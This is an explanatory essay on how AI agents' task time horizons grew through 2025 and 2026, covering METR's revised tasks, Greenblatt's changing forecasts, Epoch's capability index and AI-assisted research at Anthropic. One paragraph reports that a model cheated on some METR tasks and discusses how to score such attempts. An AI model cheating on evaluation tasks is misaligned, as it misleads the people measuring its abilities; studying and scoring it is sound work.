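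Greenblatt lowered his expectations in August, writing for Redwood Research that he expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. At the start of 2025, he had put the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at 25%, and he now put it at about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

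His estimate for the nearer date fell further because of the steps he thought had to come first. He expected models would need to reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by about the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they can do to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance, and thought that even then the remaining work would probably take more than a year.

### How new tasks changed the old results

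METR revised its task set in January 2026. As METR (2026) explained, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. It then tested 14 models again:

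| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new tasks, results fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since the start of 2024 from 109 days to 89. The models themselves had not changed, but METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

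The revision also brings GPT-5's result closer to Greenblatt's forecast. He had expected GPT-5's horizon to be 1.83 times o3's. It was 1.47 times o3's on the original tasks and 1.77 times on the revised ones.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.5, came out three months after GPT-5 and looks less impressive on the revised tasks. The horizon rose 2.1-fold on the original tasks and 1.5-fold on the revised ones, while a doubling every 170 days would have produced a 1.45-fold rise. The original tasks made GPT-5 look disappointing and Claude Opus 4.5 look like a surge, but both were fairly ordinary steps on the revised tasks.

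### The record into 2026

The next table compares METR's results on the revised tasks with two trends. The first starts from o3 and uses the four-month doubling time that Greenblatt used in July 2025. The second starts from GPT-5 and uses the 170-day doubling time he forecast in August. Both calculations use whole months.

| Model | Month | METR's 50% horizon | Four-month doubling | 170-day doubling |
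|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 11.4 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when tested | 16 hours or more | 13.6 hours | 8.5 hours |

The August forecast was very accurate for the rest of 2025 and then too low. By early 2026, models were back on the faster trend or slightly above it. Greenblatt's standard for a jump was one doubling above that trend, so Opus 4.6 would have needed a horizon of about 23 hours to meet it.

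The estimate for Opus 4.6 isn't precise enough to rule that out. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is below METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is far above any forecast here. David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the figure was, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

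On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of its calculations that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it, so the corrected values could be as low as 171 and 256 minutes. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 came after the correction, so the rise from Opus 4.5 may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

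In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because a model that capable fails too few of the tasks to show its limit. Mythos Preview could therefore be just above the trend or several times above it.

Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at 80% success, a few months later than predicted by *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. The revised tasks account for part of this result. Many people had dismissed the forecast, and a reply in the LessWrong thread called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it.

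The measured horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. In June, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of one length. It solves five honestly, fails two and cheats on three. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if METR leaves those attempts out. The 50% horizon is at that task length under the first method and longer under the other two.

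Even a precise time horizon can mislead, because multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably accounts for some of the rapid growth of 2024, since GPT-4o was at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early the next year, was at an hour. The rise since o3 is harder to explain this way because it happened above the 2-to-30-minute range.

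METR extended its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new test set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still improve exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

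### Greenblatt's reversal

Greenblatt changed his mind again in early 2026, writing for Redwood Research that his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%. His August post used the same deadline, and the new estimate is slightly higher than the one he held at the start of 2025.

Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done better than he expected, and Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. He had also seen agents finish easily checked software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

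As of 1 March, he put the 50% horizon on easily checked software that needs few new ideas at between a month and several years. He estimated that this horizon is around 20 times METR's 12 hours, which gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the lower end of that range. He thought a factor well above 100 was also plausible. He expected that by the end of 2026 the horizon on such tasks would be years to decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

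These are one person's estimates, and the range is very wide. His tests also gave much weaker results outside ordinary software. On a hard AI research problem, where earlier work had already optimised the solution well, his agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

He had thought 2025 was unusually fast because of easy gains in RL, and had expected 2026 to be a bit slower. He now expected it to be faster, partly because he thought companies would greatly increase training compute, "probably mostly pretraining". He also raised his opinion of how well RL works, but he didn't attribute the new results to agentic training alone, and his reversal wasn't a return to the argument that agentic training had been neglected.

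### What caused the rise

More agentic training, larger pretraining runs, better harnesses and more compute at run time could each have lengthened the horizon. The evidence puts much tighter limits on how much some of these factors contributed than on others.

METR's switch to new testing software can't explain the sixfold rise from o3 to Opus 4.6, because estimates from the old and new systems differ by far less than that. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5's estimate was 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. For the three models that METR ran on the revised tasks in both systems, the estimates differed by at most 3 minutes.

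But both of METR's systems were general-purpose, and a specialised harness can make a much bigger difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in a harness that any developer can use. It scored 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greenblatt thinks harnesses matter most when a task would naturally fill at least a third of the model's context window. Harnesses may therefore explain more of the results on huge software projects than of METR's trend.

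**Compute at run time.** Greenblatt attributes some of the progress in 2025 to models that spent more on each task, relative to what a person would cost. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test by the Chinese company ByteDance, suggests that this spending doesn't explain all of the progress. It gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which took human experts an average of 57 hours. Average scores rose with working time along an S-shaped curve like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL compute.

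Newer models also improved faster during a task, with the rate of improvement doubling roughly every three months among models released since September 2025. Longer working time can't explain this, because the models' rates were compared over the same hours. But newer models may use more compute per hour, which could explain some of the difference.

A small experiment with people also suggests that the gains came from the models themselves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task, and it can't show which part of Fable 5's training caused the speed-up.

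The effects of pretraining and RL are the hardest to separate, because companies often change both between releases. GPT-5 is the best evidence for RL's contribution. Greenblatt's understanding was that OpenAI probably hadn't built it on a substantially better pretrained model than before. If so, most of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 came from RL and other later training, or from compute at run time. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of GPT-5's RL was agentic, so even this case doesn't show how much RL on repository work contributed compared with RL on maths and single patches.

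The evidence for 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the gains jointly to pretraining, RL and alignment work, and does not separate their contributions. In the open experiments on SWE-bench Verified, the better starting model explained most of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 final scores, and that model had probably already received agentic training.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Zhu and colleagues found that agentic training improves recovery from errors. Together, these findings are only weak evidence that agentic training drove the trend, because a better pretrained model would also make fewer mistakes and notice more of them.

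A developer could narrow this down by publishing how its pretrained models have improved. OpenAI did some of this in November 2026 when it released the history of its pretraining perplexity, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it fell at a constant rate while software-engineering ability began improving faster, the acceleration more likely came from something other than pretraining.

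### Research that AI speeds up

Better coding agents may also have sped up every other kind of improvement. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this and published its report on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

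According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, then without that help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. On these figures, people's own work on pretraining, RL and data has sped up only a little.

If agentic training produced the coding agents that Anthropic's researchers use, it also contributed to advances in pretraining. Its total effect could then be much larger than any before-and-after comparison of benchmark scores suggests, but that effect would have arrived gradually as researchers handed more work to the agents.

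METR also thought other causes had played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These could have included new RL methods or environments, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

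Several forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines in response, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought some were overreacting and others were making changes they should have made months earlier.

### Signs that progress stayed steady or stayed narrow

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no comparable acceleration across the industry. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would reach about 165 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, as Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

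This index is a useful check because it hasn't run into the same limit as METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A model one doubling above trend should therefore score about five points above it, but Astra scored one point above. By the same rule, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every four months or so, which is close to the trend from o3 to Opus 4.6.

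A jump in software engineering ability might not show up in the overall index, because the index also includes maths and other subjects. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's comparison of the two doesn't show how fast the software scores had been rising.

Anthropic's acceleration and Epoch's steady trend are compatible. Naam, a technology writer, argues that Anthropic's public models improved so quickly partly because they were catching up with the leaders. METR's estimate also includes three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress.

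Naam thinks the benchmarks are the bigger problem. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing data on how often its models succeed at real research tasks inside the company. In an earlier essay, Naam had read those figures as showing little change in early 2026. In November, he estimated that models completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer.

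Part of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Dividing 33 by 10 gives about 3.3, which is close to Greenblatt's guess that horizons on ordinary tasks at AI companies are two to three times shorter than METR's.

But the gap is growing, which a constant difference in timing can't explain. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Researchers may have started giving agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. But the result could also mean that models are improving mainly on the clean, checkable tasks that benchmarks contain.

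Epoch got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own staff (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

### What each view predicted

People who thought developers had neglected agentic training expected software ability to rise well above trend once developers scaled it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had scaled it by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was running large amounts of RL with tools by 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were not above the four-month trend, and Opus 4.6 was only slightly above it. Mythos Preview's horizon is too uncertain to show whether ability jumped, but Epoch's index makes a large jump unlikely, at least for released models.

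The forecast did better on the easily checked programming tasks that Greenblatt had singled out. If his estimates for 2026 are right, agents improved on those tasks far more than he expected. But the gains came later than the original argument implied, and much of the improvement may come from agents testing their own work for days. Nesov also allowed two years for learning to do RL well, a period that runs into 2027, so a later jump is still possible.

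The view that agentic training was already part of the trend predicted the released models best. Greenblatt expected steady advances to keep progress near its existing rate, and both METR's series and Epoch's index roughly fit that, though his figure of 170 days was too slow by early 2026. The steady trend doesn't confirm his explanation, since improvements in pretraining could have produced the same trend. The most serious evidence against this view is Anthropic's internal acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and the low end of METR's interval for the actual speed-up is 1.3.

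Ord's argument about falling returns is harder to test because it concerns the gain from each increase in RL compute, and the companies haven't published enough to calculate that. Progress clearly continued, with the horizon rising sixfold in ten months, but this could have required enormous increases in compute, or better methods that made up for poor returns. Nesov's prediction of a slowdown once RL caught up with pretraining has no support yet, since Epoch's trend line had not flattened by September 2026.

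Ord was better at predicting which skills would improve. He expected RL to deepen the skills that companies train for without adding much breadth. That fits METR's November finding that models lag on judgment, and the poor results on ordinary work at Epoch, OpenAI and Google.
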